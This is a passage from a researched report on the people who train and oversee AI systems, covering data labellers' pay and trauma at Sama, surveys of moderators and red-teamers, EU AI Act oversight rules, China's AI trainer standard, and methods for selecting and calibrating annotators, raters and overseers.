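The pause didn't stop all recruitment. Days later, xAI was advertising for a Chinese-language tutor to improve Grok's speech, according to *xAI recruits Chinese AI tutors in push into China* (Liang, 2026). It also brought in an engineer from the satellite service Starlink to run the training team, which Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) described as having "hundreds of experts". xAI never said how many specialists it had started with, so its promise of a tenfold increase can't be checked. A team in the hundreds would meet the promise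 only if xAI had begun with a few dozen.

xAI has since found another source of training data. It merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026, and in August Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their own work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). An engineer's drawings or emails could then serve as training examples without the engineer ever taking a job as a tutor. This supplies specialist knowledge cheaply, but it raises the question of consent in a new form. The most recent reported cuts, in November 2026, affected a different team, which worked on Grok's image and video tool.

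### The case for a flexible pool

GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, so part of the employers' case has to come from other companies. Cognizant, which supplied Google with staff for YouTube Music, told Fortune (2024) that "ramp-downs and ramp-ups of projects are a normal part" of its business. When the YouTube Music contract ended, Cognizant moved the workers to a "bench", where they had seven weeks of paid time to train and look for another role in the company. A contractor that can't move people between projects has to dismiss them when one ends and recruit again for the next.

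A shared pool also needs fewer people when demand varies from week to week. Suppose an employer has four kinds of task, each of which needs an average of 100 workers a week, with a standard deviation of 20. To cover all but the busiest weeks, the employer staffs each task at two standard deviations above the average. Four separate teams then need 140 people each, or 560 in total. If demand for each task varies independently, busy weeks for one will often be quiet weeks for another, and the standard deviation for all four together is only 40. A shared pool staffed by the same rule needs 480 people, 80 fewer than the separate teams.

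That saving shrinks if demand for the tasks rises together, as it might before a model launch, when developers want ratings, fact-checks and red-teaming all at once. If demand is perfectly correlated across tasks, the saving disappears and the pool needs 560 people. The saving also depends on workers being nearly as good at every task as a dedicated team would be. If switching between tasks makes them about 14% less productive, the pool again needs 560 people.

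Workers can benefit from flexibility too. Two-thirds of workers in the union's survey spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. One Outlier worker complained of being stuck on a project with no work because the company wouldn't move people off it. A more flexible pool would have helped that worker. But when waiting is unpaid, workers bear much of the cost of uneven demand, and their employer has less reason to reduce the waiting.

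Lower wages are another attraction for employers. GlobalLogic's own super raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, according to Goreja, while subcontractors paid $18 to $22 for the same work. Turnover may cancel some of that saving. In their letter, the raters put the cost of replacing an employee at 30% to 50% of salary for entry-level jobs and up to 150% for specialised ones, though these figures come from a union in a pay dispute. They also reported that raters were turning down jobs as editors and reviewers because these brought little or no extra pay. An employer that can't fill those jobs has fewer people to catch other raters' mistakes.

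The last argument for a pool is that workers come to know the product. Someone who has rated thousands of Gemini's answers knows how it tends to fail, which should help with fact-checking and red-teaming. But that knowledge takes time to develop, and the median respondent in the union's survey had been with their employer for only one year. An employer can keep this benefit without treating workers as interchangeable. Waymo, for example, certifies its remote agents separately for each type of request.

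## Moving labellers onto harmful content: Sama in Nairobi

Some of Google's raters came across violent and sexual material that they had never agreed to see. At Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with a large office in Nairobi, handling such material became part of the business. Facebook's owner, Meta, first hired Sama in 2017 to label data for training AI, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Within two years the Nairobi office was also moderating content, which means deciding whether posts break a platform's rules. Some of the posts showed beheadings and child abuse.

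Moderation and annotation both involve applying a written policy to one item after another, but the experience can be very different. Hellerstein (2023) reports in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* that one Sama moderator, a former university science teacher, saw his friends' faces in the material within a few weeks of starting.

### Reading abusive text for OpenAI

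In November 2021 OpenAI began sending Sama tens of thousands of passages of text to label, to train a filter that would keep ChatGPT from producing violent, hateful or sexually abusive language. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Sama divided about three dozen workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo (2023) reported this in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, drawing on internal documents, payslips and interviews with four of the workers.

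The workers and Sama disagree about the conditions.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $1.44 for most, up to $2 for those who checked others' work | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare, because of pressure to produce; two workers said they were offered only group sessions, and one said managers refused requests for individual ones | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

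The number of passages determines how much abuse people read. Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. If they averaged 500 words, someone reading 240 words a minute would need about 8.7 hours to read 250 passages and 2.4 hours to read 70.

All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them, and one had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any work without penalty, that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content, and that one-to-one counselling was available.

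Perrigo doesn't report what Sama told the workers before they started, but their pay gave them a reason not to refuse the work. The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. Moving to ordinary labelling would have cut that income by almost 30%, not counting any commission.

### Why the contract ended early

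In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot project for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images. It delivered 1,400, some of which were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse, according to a billing document. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions only after the work began. It said it ended the pilot after its East African staff raised concerns, and also cancelled the text labelling eight months early. Sama dismissed the employees who had failed to have the request properly vetted. OpenAI said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened the images in question.

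Workers said their managers gave them another reason for ending the OpenAI work, which was bad publicity. On 14 February TIME had published an investigation into Sama's treatment of its Facebook moderators, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the work. Both the images and the publicity could have contributed.

Ending the project protected the workers from further exposure, but most moved to other work and lost the explicit-content bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled telling the company that the project was "a way to provide for our families".

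### Leaving moderation, keeping annotation

In January 2023 Sama announced it would stop moderation and text labelling by March and focus on image annotation. TIME reported that Sama blamed the economic climate, and that its Facebook moderation contract had been worth $3.9 million in 2022. About 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs. Sama promised them severance pay and 12 months of "well-being support", and encouraged them to apply for vacancies at its offices in Kenya and Uganda. The layoffs were especially hard on foreign staff whose work permits depended on the job.

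Meta kept about 1,500 Sama workers on data labelling, which included adding animations such as bunny ears to picture filters, according to the report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That work has since shrunk too. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

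The legal dispute began in May 2022, when Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta over working conditions. Another 43 moderators went to court in March 2023. According to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), they argued that Meta was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. An English version of the investigation, *Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, reports that Sama took the matter to Kenya's president. Moderators have also challenged the dismissal of more than 180 people and alleged discriminatory hiring.

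In August 2023 Meta agreed to mediation over the dismissals, TRT Afrika reported, but the wider dispute was still unresolved in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was calling for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Thirty former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, an average of 120 million each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

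Meta has argued that Kenyan courts can't hear Motaung's case because the company doesn't trade in Kenya. In a separate case about hate speech in Ethiopia, the High Court rejected a similar argument because Facebook was running a content review centre in Nairobi when the case began (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). That ruling helps the moderators on jurisdiction, but it doesn't settle whether Meta was responsible for their working conditions.

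### Why accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide

Placing bunny ears accurately shows that a labeller can follow a guideline and concentrate. The work isn't distressing, so a high score is weak evidence of whether they can read descriptions of abuse all day. An employer would learn a little more from a short trial with harmful material, but would miss effects that build up over months.

Labelling harmful content also calls for different judgements. In March 2022 a Sama worker was labelling an explicit story that began with a rape, after which the victim appeared to reciprocate. The worker asked OpenAI whether the story counted as sexual violence. Perrigo found no record of an answer. A good annotator should ask in such cases, but she could notice the ambiguity only by reading the passage closely. Workers who skim to protect themselves will miss such details.

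Exposure to harmful material can also lower the quality of the work over time. In *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), one content worker said that becoming hardened to such material could cloud their judgement. An employer who tests accuracy only at the start would miss any such decline.

Consent is just as specific to the task. A worker who agrees to label street scenes hasn't agreed to read about torture, and would have to consent again before collecting pictures of abuse, even after agreeing to read about it. Published accounts don't show how many people Sama moved from ordinary images to abusive text, but the company's work changed enough that consent to one project could not cover the next.

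### What surveys of moderators have found

The best evidence on rates of harm comes from moderators at other companies. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. They scored each moderator's distress from 0 to 40 using ten questions about the past week. The table compares their results with those of earlier surveys that recruited moderators anonymously online.

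| | Earlier online surveys | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| Score associated with clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

Traumatised people may have been more likely to answer the open surveys, which could explain some of the difference. This is less of a problem at the single company, where the response rate was 80%. But neither set of figures includes a comparison group in similar jobs without harmful content, so they don't show how much of the distress the work caused.

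Frequency of exposure is a better clue. Moderators who saw distressing material daily scored about 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The pattern was similar for secondary trauma, the symptoms people can develop from witnessing others' suffering. This suggests that exposure matters, but the survey counted material that moderators *found* distressing, and someone already in distress may find more material distressing.

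Of the 89 people in the survey who had moved into moderation from customer support, half said the move had improved their wellbeing. Moderation work varies in how grim it is, and some support jobs are unpleasant too.

Surveys of current staff can also miss people who left because the work harmed them. Suppose 20 of 100 moderators develop serious symptoms, and 10 of those 20 leave, along with 8 of the other 80. A survey of the 82 who remain would find serious symptoms in 12% instead of 20%.

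This is a concern with a more encouraging study by TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs moderators. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 of its moderators who were offered resilience training. Their average secondary trauma score stayed low and did not rise significantly, while burnout, resilience and satisfaction with helping others all worsened slightly. Only 131 had data for the last period, 11 to 16 months into the job, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had left the company. The study also had no untrained comparison group, so it doesn't show that the training worked.

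### Red-teamers have to imagine the harm

A moderator reviews what somebody else has made, but a red-teamer may have to think like an abuser to get a model to produce something abusive. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that this active role creates a distinct risk. A red-teamer might learn to write like a white supremacist, get a model to produce racist text, and then feel guilty about being good at it.

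Pendse and colleagues reason from other occupations rather than from new data on red-teamers. Their examples include actors who take on traits of their characters, and soldiers who killed in war and had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than others with similar exposure to violence. They also cite an experiment in which people gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual character. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, but their response was weaker when they could communicate with her only by text. The comparison with red-teaming is plausible, but red-teamers don't kill anyone, and stress during an experiment is much less serious than lasting harm.

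There is little direct empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) noted. In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI, and interviewed 22. Only nine of the survey respondents were red-teamers, and just four of those did only red-teaming.

Across the whole group, people who spent more hours a week with the content, or more hours without a break, tended to sleep worse. On average, sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Interviewees described guilt, hypervigilance and the strain of adopting hateful points of view. These accounts show that some content workers suffer, but nine red-teamers are far too few to estimate how many do or to tell whether red-teaming is worse than moderation.

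Red-teamers in the survey spent a median of 15 hours a week with the content, while most of the whole group spent 30 to 40 hours. Shorter exposure might offset some of the strain of creating the material. Experiences also vary with the task, and Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's red-teamers generally felt positive about their experiences.

### Which protections have evidence behind them

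**Limits on exposure** have the strongest support. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw harmful content weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who seldom saw it. A rota that keeps anyone from seeing it daily might therefore help, although more people would be exposed to cover the same volume. Nobody has tested this directly or established a safe number of hours.

Employers can also reduce the impact of each piece of harmful content. Savio and colleagues cite studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced moderators' negative feelings without making them less efficient. These tools have to be optional, because one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees needed unfiltered images to understand the context. They don't help much with text, and a high quota can cancel the benefit by filling the time saved with more abusive content.

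The case for **informed consent** rests more on ethics than on measured health effects. Content workers told Zhang and colleagues that they wanted to be warned before they started about the activities, the kinds of material and the possible effects. A general warning at hiring isn't enough if the work changes, as it did at Sama. The employer should ask for consent again before each new kind of material and accept a worker's refusal.

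OpenAI believed that workers had a right to refuse the work, but refusing meant giving up the bonus. A company that pays extra for harmful work could keep paying the bonus for a fixed period after someone moves to another task, so that protecting their health doesn't immediately cut their pay. There is no direct evidence that this improves mental health, but it would make workers' consent more credible.

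**Specialist counselling** has mixed results. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but not significantly lower distress. Distressed moderators may be more likely to seek help, which could hide a benefit. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed, whether or not they used the services. Pendse and colleagues recommend counsellors who are independent of the employer, and paid peer supporters who know the work. An earlier survey they cite linked talking to colleagues with lower distress, so forbidding workers to discuss what they see could harm them.

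For red-teamers, Pendse and colleagues also suggest borrowing "de-roling" from the theatre, where actors deliberately step out of character after a performance. A red-teamer could use a separate account for attacks and then discuss with colleagues how the session felt. These ideas are easy to try but untested in red-teaming. Employers could also supply ready-made prompts. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees found these reassuring because the ideas weren't their own, but a red-teamer who only runs prepared attacks is less likely to find a new fault.

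### Screening for resilience

TaskUs gives applicants a psychological test meant to predict who will do well and who is at risk of harm. The company also explains the role and asks for their informed agreement. Screening could spare some people serious harm, but it could also exclude applicants because of past depression or trauma, and disability law in many countries protects people with such histories.

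Even a fairly good test would reject many people who would have coped. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants would develop serious symptoms, and a test flags 70% of them and 20% of the others. The employer would turn away 250 people, of whom 180 would have been fine. Of the 750 it accepted, 30 would still become ill. An employer who trusted the test too much might neglect those 30, or blame them for not being resilient enough.

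Screening could also lower the quality of the work. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues that a team needs people with varied experience, but that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group can have lasting effects. A test that rejects people who react strongly to such material may remove those best able to recognise it. Employers can avoid much of this problem by describing the work honestly, letting applicants choose, and offering other work to those who change their minds. This approach also doesn't require anyone to disclose a medical history.

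## What official rules require of workers: the EU AI Act and China's AI trainer standard

Sama, Uber and Waymo largely decided for themselves who was fit for the work. Two sets of official rules offer outside standards. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers people who oversee AI systems in use. China's occupational standard for "AI trainers" covers people who label data and test algorithms.

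### Providers and deployers

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as an organisation that uses an AI system professionally under its own authority. If a software company sells a program that scores job interviews and a supermarket chain uses it to choose staff, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

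The main rules on oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the central rule, Article 14. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

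- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26(2), the deployer chooses the overseer, a job Article 14 does not give to the provider. The deployer must pick people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted from activeMind.legal's *Article 26*). The paragraph requires no diploma, exam or minimum hours of training, and the next one leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary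 of the rule. An auditor could use those logs to check what an overseer missed.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 says the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Governments can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the law treats it as disproportionate, although a false match could do serious harm in any of those settings.

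### What applies now

As of December 2026, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed both without changing the wording of Article 14 or Article 26(2). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by August 2027. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

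Even then, the rules will cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A supermarket chain that installs an interview-scoring program in 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid Article 26(2) indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

These articles would not cover several of the overseers described in earlier sections. The Act leaves cars mostly to vehicle law, so the articles would not apply directly to a European company with remote staff like Waymo's. They usually don't cover a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands either, because fixing a website is not a high-risk use. They are more likely to cover a medical chatbot, if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The Commission can limit Article 14 for such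 products where existing law protects people equally well, but it cannot limit Article 26 this way, so a hospital would still have to choose competent overseers.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is already in force and applies to all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's experience and training and where they will use the system. Under the new text, they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

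The duty extends to others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf, so a company can't avoid it by outsourcing oversight. But a company could now comply by offering a sensible course, even if half its staff learned little from it. Article 4 sets a minimum for general awareness and doesn't measure whether someone can do a particular job.

### From legal words to a job description

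"Competence", "authority" and "support" are too vague for a job advertisement. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) offers four more practical conditions, which *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) summarises as epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Faas and colleagues drew on the same four in their work on motivation.

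A hiring example from Gaube and colleagues makes the conditions easier to apply. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and the errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to interview in person. The table matches each condition with the closest wording in Articles 14 and 26(2) and suggests what it would mean for the manager.

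| Condition | Closest wording in the Act | What the manager needs |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access: knowing enough about the system and the effects of intervening | Understand capacities and limitations; interpret output; competence and training | To know that bad sound can lower a score, and to recognise a good answer in the recording |
| Causal power: being able to change what the system does | Override, reverse or stop; authority | Permission to ignore a score and invite the applicant anyway |
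| Self-control: being in command of one's own actions | Awareness of automation bias; support | Enough rest and time to check, and no threats from anyone who wants a particular result |
| Fitting intentions: wanting to do the job properly | None | A reason to care about wrongly rejected applicants, even when checking slows down hiring |

The Act covers the first two conditions much better than the last two. "Support" could include reasonable hours and staffing, but neither article mentions them. Uber's test operator shows why this matters, because she had most of the knowledge and all the power she needed, but her attention failed.

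The conditions also help distinguish a provider's failure from a deployer's. If the program never displays the transcription error rate, the provider has withheld information that even an expert would need. If the program displays the rate but the manager has never learned what it means, the deployer has chosen or trained the manager badly. If the manager understands the rate but has 300 applications to get through by lunchtime, more training won't fix the lack of time.

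### Three overseers for one hiring system

No single person is likely to have all the skills needed to oversee the hiring system, so Gaube and colleagues divide the work among three people. The first does live oversight, and the other two look at the system as a whole.

| Overseer | What they watch | Training | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager (real-time) | Sound quality, accents and transcription errors for each applicant | Judging applicants, and using the score as one aid among others | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
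| Technician (systemic) | Technical benchmarks, fairness measures and shifts in scores between groups | Reading technical benchmarks | Warn the others, or stop the scoring |
| Compliance officer (compliance) | Problems that the other two report | Judging whether a problem is a fairness issue | Stop the scoring and propose a remedy |

Only the technician can detect some faults. Suppose the program scores non-native speakers five points too low on average, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15. A manager who sees a score of 62 can't tell that it should have been 67. A technician who compares 400 applicants from each group would expect a gap of about one point by chance, so a gap of five would stand out. But the manager can recognise a good answer from a nervous applicant, which the technician might miss. Neither necessarily knows when a gap amounts to unlawful discrimination.

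Dividing the work can leave no one responsible for a problem. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two of the designated overseers when they wrote down the roles and decision thresholds. The manager might assume that the technician would catch a faulty transcription, while the technician assumed that the manager was listening to the recordings. Job descriptions therefore have to state who acts on which warning, as well as what each person knows.

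The manager also has a conflict of interest, because the same person is responsible for filling posts quickly and for checking the tool that makes this possible. Baum and Laux suggest that when one person must both run and oversee a process, an independent overseer at another level can provide some of the distance that person lacks. In this example, that is a reason to have a technician and a compliance officer who don't report to the head of recruitment.

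The same approach leads to different skill requirements in other fields. In the air traffic control example from Gaube and colleagues, controllers need deep knowledge of traffic patterns, aircraft performance and weather to reject bad recommendations immediately. Their supervisors watch the workload across several sectors and need to know how the automated tools behave overall. A general certificate in AI oversight would be weak evidence that someone could do either job.

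### Why compliance is hard to test

An inspector could turn Article 14 into a checklist. Langer and colleagues give sample items: the overseer has been told about automation bias, has received adequate training, and has a stop button. Such a list is easy to use and catches obvious failures, such as an overseer who can't stop the system. But it can't show that the overseer notices errors. Uber's operator would have passed all three items if Uber had also warned her about automation bias. In Anthropic's coding study, the paid testers could have refused the dangerous command, but most of them approved it.

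Adding items to a list of requirements doesn't solve the problem. Langer and colleagues point out that such a list could go on forever, with ever more detailed items on overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift. Some requirements are also psychological, and a person who can explain automation bias correctly in a quiz may still trust the next score too much.

The alternative is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override the right decisions. This is much closer to the law's purpose, but it requires people who know how to run such studies and a lot of data for a reliable result. Suppose an inspector plants ten faulty scores and passes any overseer who catches at least nine. An overseer who normally catches 70% of faults would have a 15% chance of passing, and one who normally catches 90% would have a 26% chance of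 failing. With 50 planted faults and a pass mark of 41, those chances fall to about 4% and 2%. But if the test is kept realistic by making only one score in a hundred faulty, each overseer has to review 5,000 scores.

The result may also not hold after the system is updated, because the update could introduce kinds of errors the overseer has never seen. A new overseer would need a new test. Questions of fairness may not even have an agreed answer key because, as Langer and colleagues note, the various definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. An inspector would therefore find it harder to plant an "unfair" score that every expert would reject than a garbled transcript that is known to be wrong.

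Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with practical tests, using the tests where a checklist leaves doubt. But a checklist may raise no doubt even when there is reason for it, as would have happened with Uber's operator. It might be better to decide who needs testing by how much harm a missed error could do. A bank that rejects thousands of loan applications a week would then have to test its overseers even if the checklist raised no doubt about them.

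An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Many people read it as requiring a human in the decision chain, and someone who approves every result without looking might appear to satisfy that. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act demands more, since an overseer has to be prepared and able to intervene. The extra protection will depend on whether regulators check for it.

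### China's grades for AI trainers

China has defined the work of building AI in more detail than the EU AI Act does. The government recognised "AI trainer" as an occupation in 2020 and published a national skill standard for it in 2021. The standard describes AI trainers as people who use training software to manage databases, set an algorithm's parameters, design how people interact with a product and track its performance. It names two roles, data annotator and AI algorithm tester, and has five grades.

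Workers in the two lowest grades collect, clean and label data and run existing systems. Those in the second-lowest grade also review labelled data. Workers from the third grade up analyse what a business needs, write data-processing rules, test algorithms, help design systems and train junior colleagues. Candidates take a theory exam and a practical test, and the top two grades also require an expert review. The certificate measures skill but is not a licence, so employers can hire people without it.

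This progression fits what annotation projects need. Following a guideline, checking other people's labels and writing a guideline require different levels of skill, and a candidate's grade gives an employer some idea of which of these the person can do. The certificate is weaker evidence of subject knowledge. A senior AI trainer may write excellent labelling rules and still miss the error that an expert reviewer caught in a Humanity's Last Exam question about ampoules.

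The Chinese standard has little bearing on live oversight as the EU understands it. The trainer's job includes running and maintaining a system, but that is different from protecting an applicant or a patient from a particular bad decision. The AI Act covers live oversight but has little bearing on the work of training a system. It excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It sets quality criteria for the data used to train high-risk systems, but the provider decides who labels the data.

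### Raters and red-teamers

Neither set of rules fully covers preference raters. The 2021 Chinese standard, published a year before ChatGPT made RLHF widely known, does not include rating as one of its two lines of work. An annotator's certificate might show that a rater can follow instructions, but not that the rater can avoid being swayed by a wrong answer that sounds confident. Articles 14 and 26(2) of the EU AI Act don't apply to raters, because comparing answers for training is not oversight of a system in use. Article 4 might cover some raters, such as those who rate a product already on the market, but it requires only support for general AI literacy. These articles would not have stopped Google from telling raters not to skip questions outside their field.

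Red-teamers get slightly more attention. China's algorithm testers do related work, but they measure whether a system performs as expected, while red-teamers look for faults that nobody has thought of. The European Union mentions red-teaming in its 2026 amendments, in connection with a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The explanatory text allows red-teaming to check that a system complies, where national law provides a defence. The text settles whether such testing can be legal, but sets no requirements for testers' skills, consent or psychological support.

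The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. Under a voluntary 2025 code of practice, evaluation teams should combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are assessing, much like the mixed teams that Chang and colleagues used. This is probably the closest EU rules come to a competence requirement for red-teamers. It applies to the team as a whole, so a team can include a gifted attacker with no formal qualifications.

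### The argument over fixed credentials

Such loose rules are defensible. A required degree or certificate would shut out people who are good at the work, and red-teaming competitions have found many of their best attackers without requiring either. Credentials can also become outdated, and a 2021 standard already lacks two of the four jobs. The skills needed vary between systems. Langer and colleagues note that overseeing autonomous vehicles may require hours of vigilance, while overseeing hiring and credit scoring may require training in ethical reasoning. Compliance costs matter too, and the European Union softened Article 4 partly because strict literacy duties burdened small companies most.

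But Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it did as the best option available. Small companies may suffer most from the uncertainty, since they can't afford a department to work out what "necessary competence" means. Some might decide not to use AI at all. Concern for small companies can therefore support clearer rules as well as looser ones.

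Much of the case against requiring credentials does not apply to requiring a practical test. Whatever their qualifications, hiring managers could be required to find the garbled transcripts in a set of recorded interviews, and to repeat the test after a major update. Waymo already certifies its remote agents in a similar way. The agent who misjudged the school bus shows that passing such a test does not guarantee good judgment, but the test measures something closer to the job than a certificate does.

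Cost is the harder objection, because few supermarket chains could design such a test. The software company could design one for all its customers. It knows how its program tends to fail, and Article 14 already requires providers to build in oversight measures or identify ones for deployers to carry out. But the company would have an interest in making the test easy, since customers don't want to hear that their managers have failed, so someone independent would need to choose at least some of the questions.

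## Choosing, training and testing people for each role

No single practical test suits all four jobs. The table matches selection, training, checks and pay to what each job demands.

| | Annotator | Rater | Red-teamer | Overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection test | Label items with known answers, plus some that the guideline doesn't cover | Compare answers, some with a persuasive error, with time to check facts | A paid trial against a real system | A long simulated shift with rare faults |
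| Initial training | Calibration rounds | Calibration on facts and policy, but not on taste | Varied examples of past faults, and how to report a new one | Normal behaviour, typical faults and taking over |
| Continuing check | Planted items, and a second label on a sample | Planted errors, and old pairs in reverse order | Distinct faults that someone else confirms | Planted faults, and a review of every intervention |
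| Pay | Hourly, including time spent on queries | Hourly, including time spent on research | Hourly, with a bonus for each new fault | Hourly, with no bonus for output |
| Sign that the worker should retrain or move | Errors cluster around one rule | Often picks the longer or the first answer | Keeps submitting variations on old attacks | Misses planted faults, or approves faster as the work gets harder |

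Hardly any of this advice comes from experiments that compared two ways of managing AI workers. The advice for annotators, raters and red-teamers draws on projects such as InstructGPT and Gray Swan's competitions, which usually show only how one arrangement turned out. The advice for overseers relies heavily on research in airport security, where the search for rare faults has been studied in much more detail.

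### Calibrating annotators and raters

In a calibration round, several people label the same items separately, then discuss where their labels differ. The employer clarifies the guideline and runs another round with new items, because people may remember the answers to the old ones. The rounds can stop when a new batch no longer requires a change to the guideline. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that the rounds don't produce perfect agreement.

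Raters need calibration only when the developer wants them to judge alike, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Raters who represent the public only need to understand the task.

Someone outside the group should write the answers to planted items, in case calibration has led everyone to the same wrong reading of the guideline. Some of these items should have no correct label under the guideline, so that the right response is to raise a query. Otherwise the test rewards people who guess well. For raters, the planted pairs should differ in something checkable, such as a wrong dose, because a preference for a shorter answer should not be marked as a mistake.

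Adjudication settles the disagreements that remain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an Australian breast cancer screening service where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. But the paper also cites a laboratory study in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets, though other studies have found more benefit from a second reader.

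An adjudicator should therefore also check some items on which both annotators agreed. If 4% of the agreed labels are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 98% chance of containing at least one error. A sample of that size is enough to show that errors exist, but not to estimate their rate precisely.

Routing by expertise means sending each item to someone who can judge it. The safer method is to test workers in each subject first and send them only items from subjects they have passed. Workers can also be allowed to skip unfamiliar items, but only as a backup, because they don't always recognise the limits of their knowledge.

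Paying by the item undermines all of these methods. Suppose an annotator earns 20 cents an item and labels one a minute, which comes to €12 an hour. Stopping for five minutes to report an ambiguous rule costs the annotator €1, while guessing costs nothing. An hour of calibration costs €12 unless the employer pays for it separately, and reading a difficult item before passing it to an expert also goes unpaid. An employer who wants to keep piece rates should at least pay for time spent on queries, skipped items and meetings.

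### Finding and rewarding red-teamers

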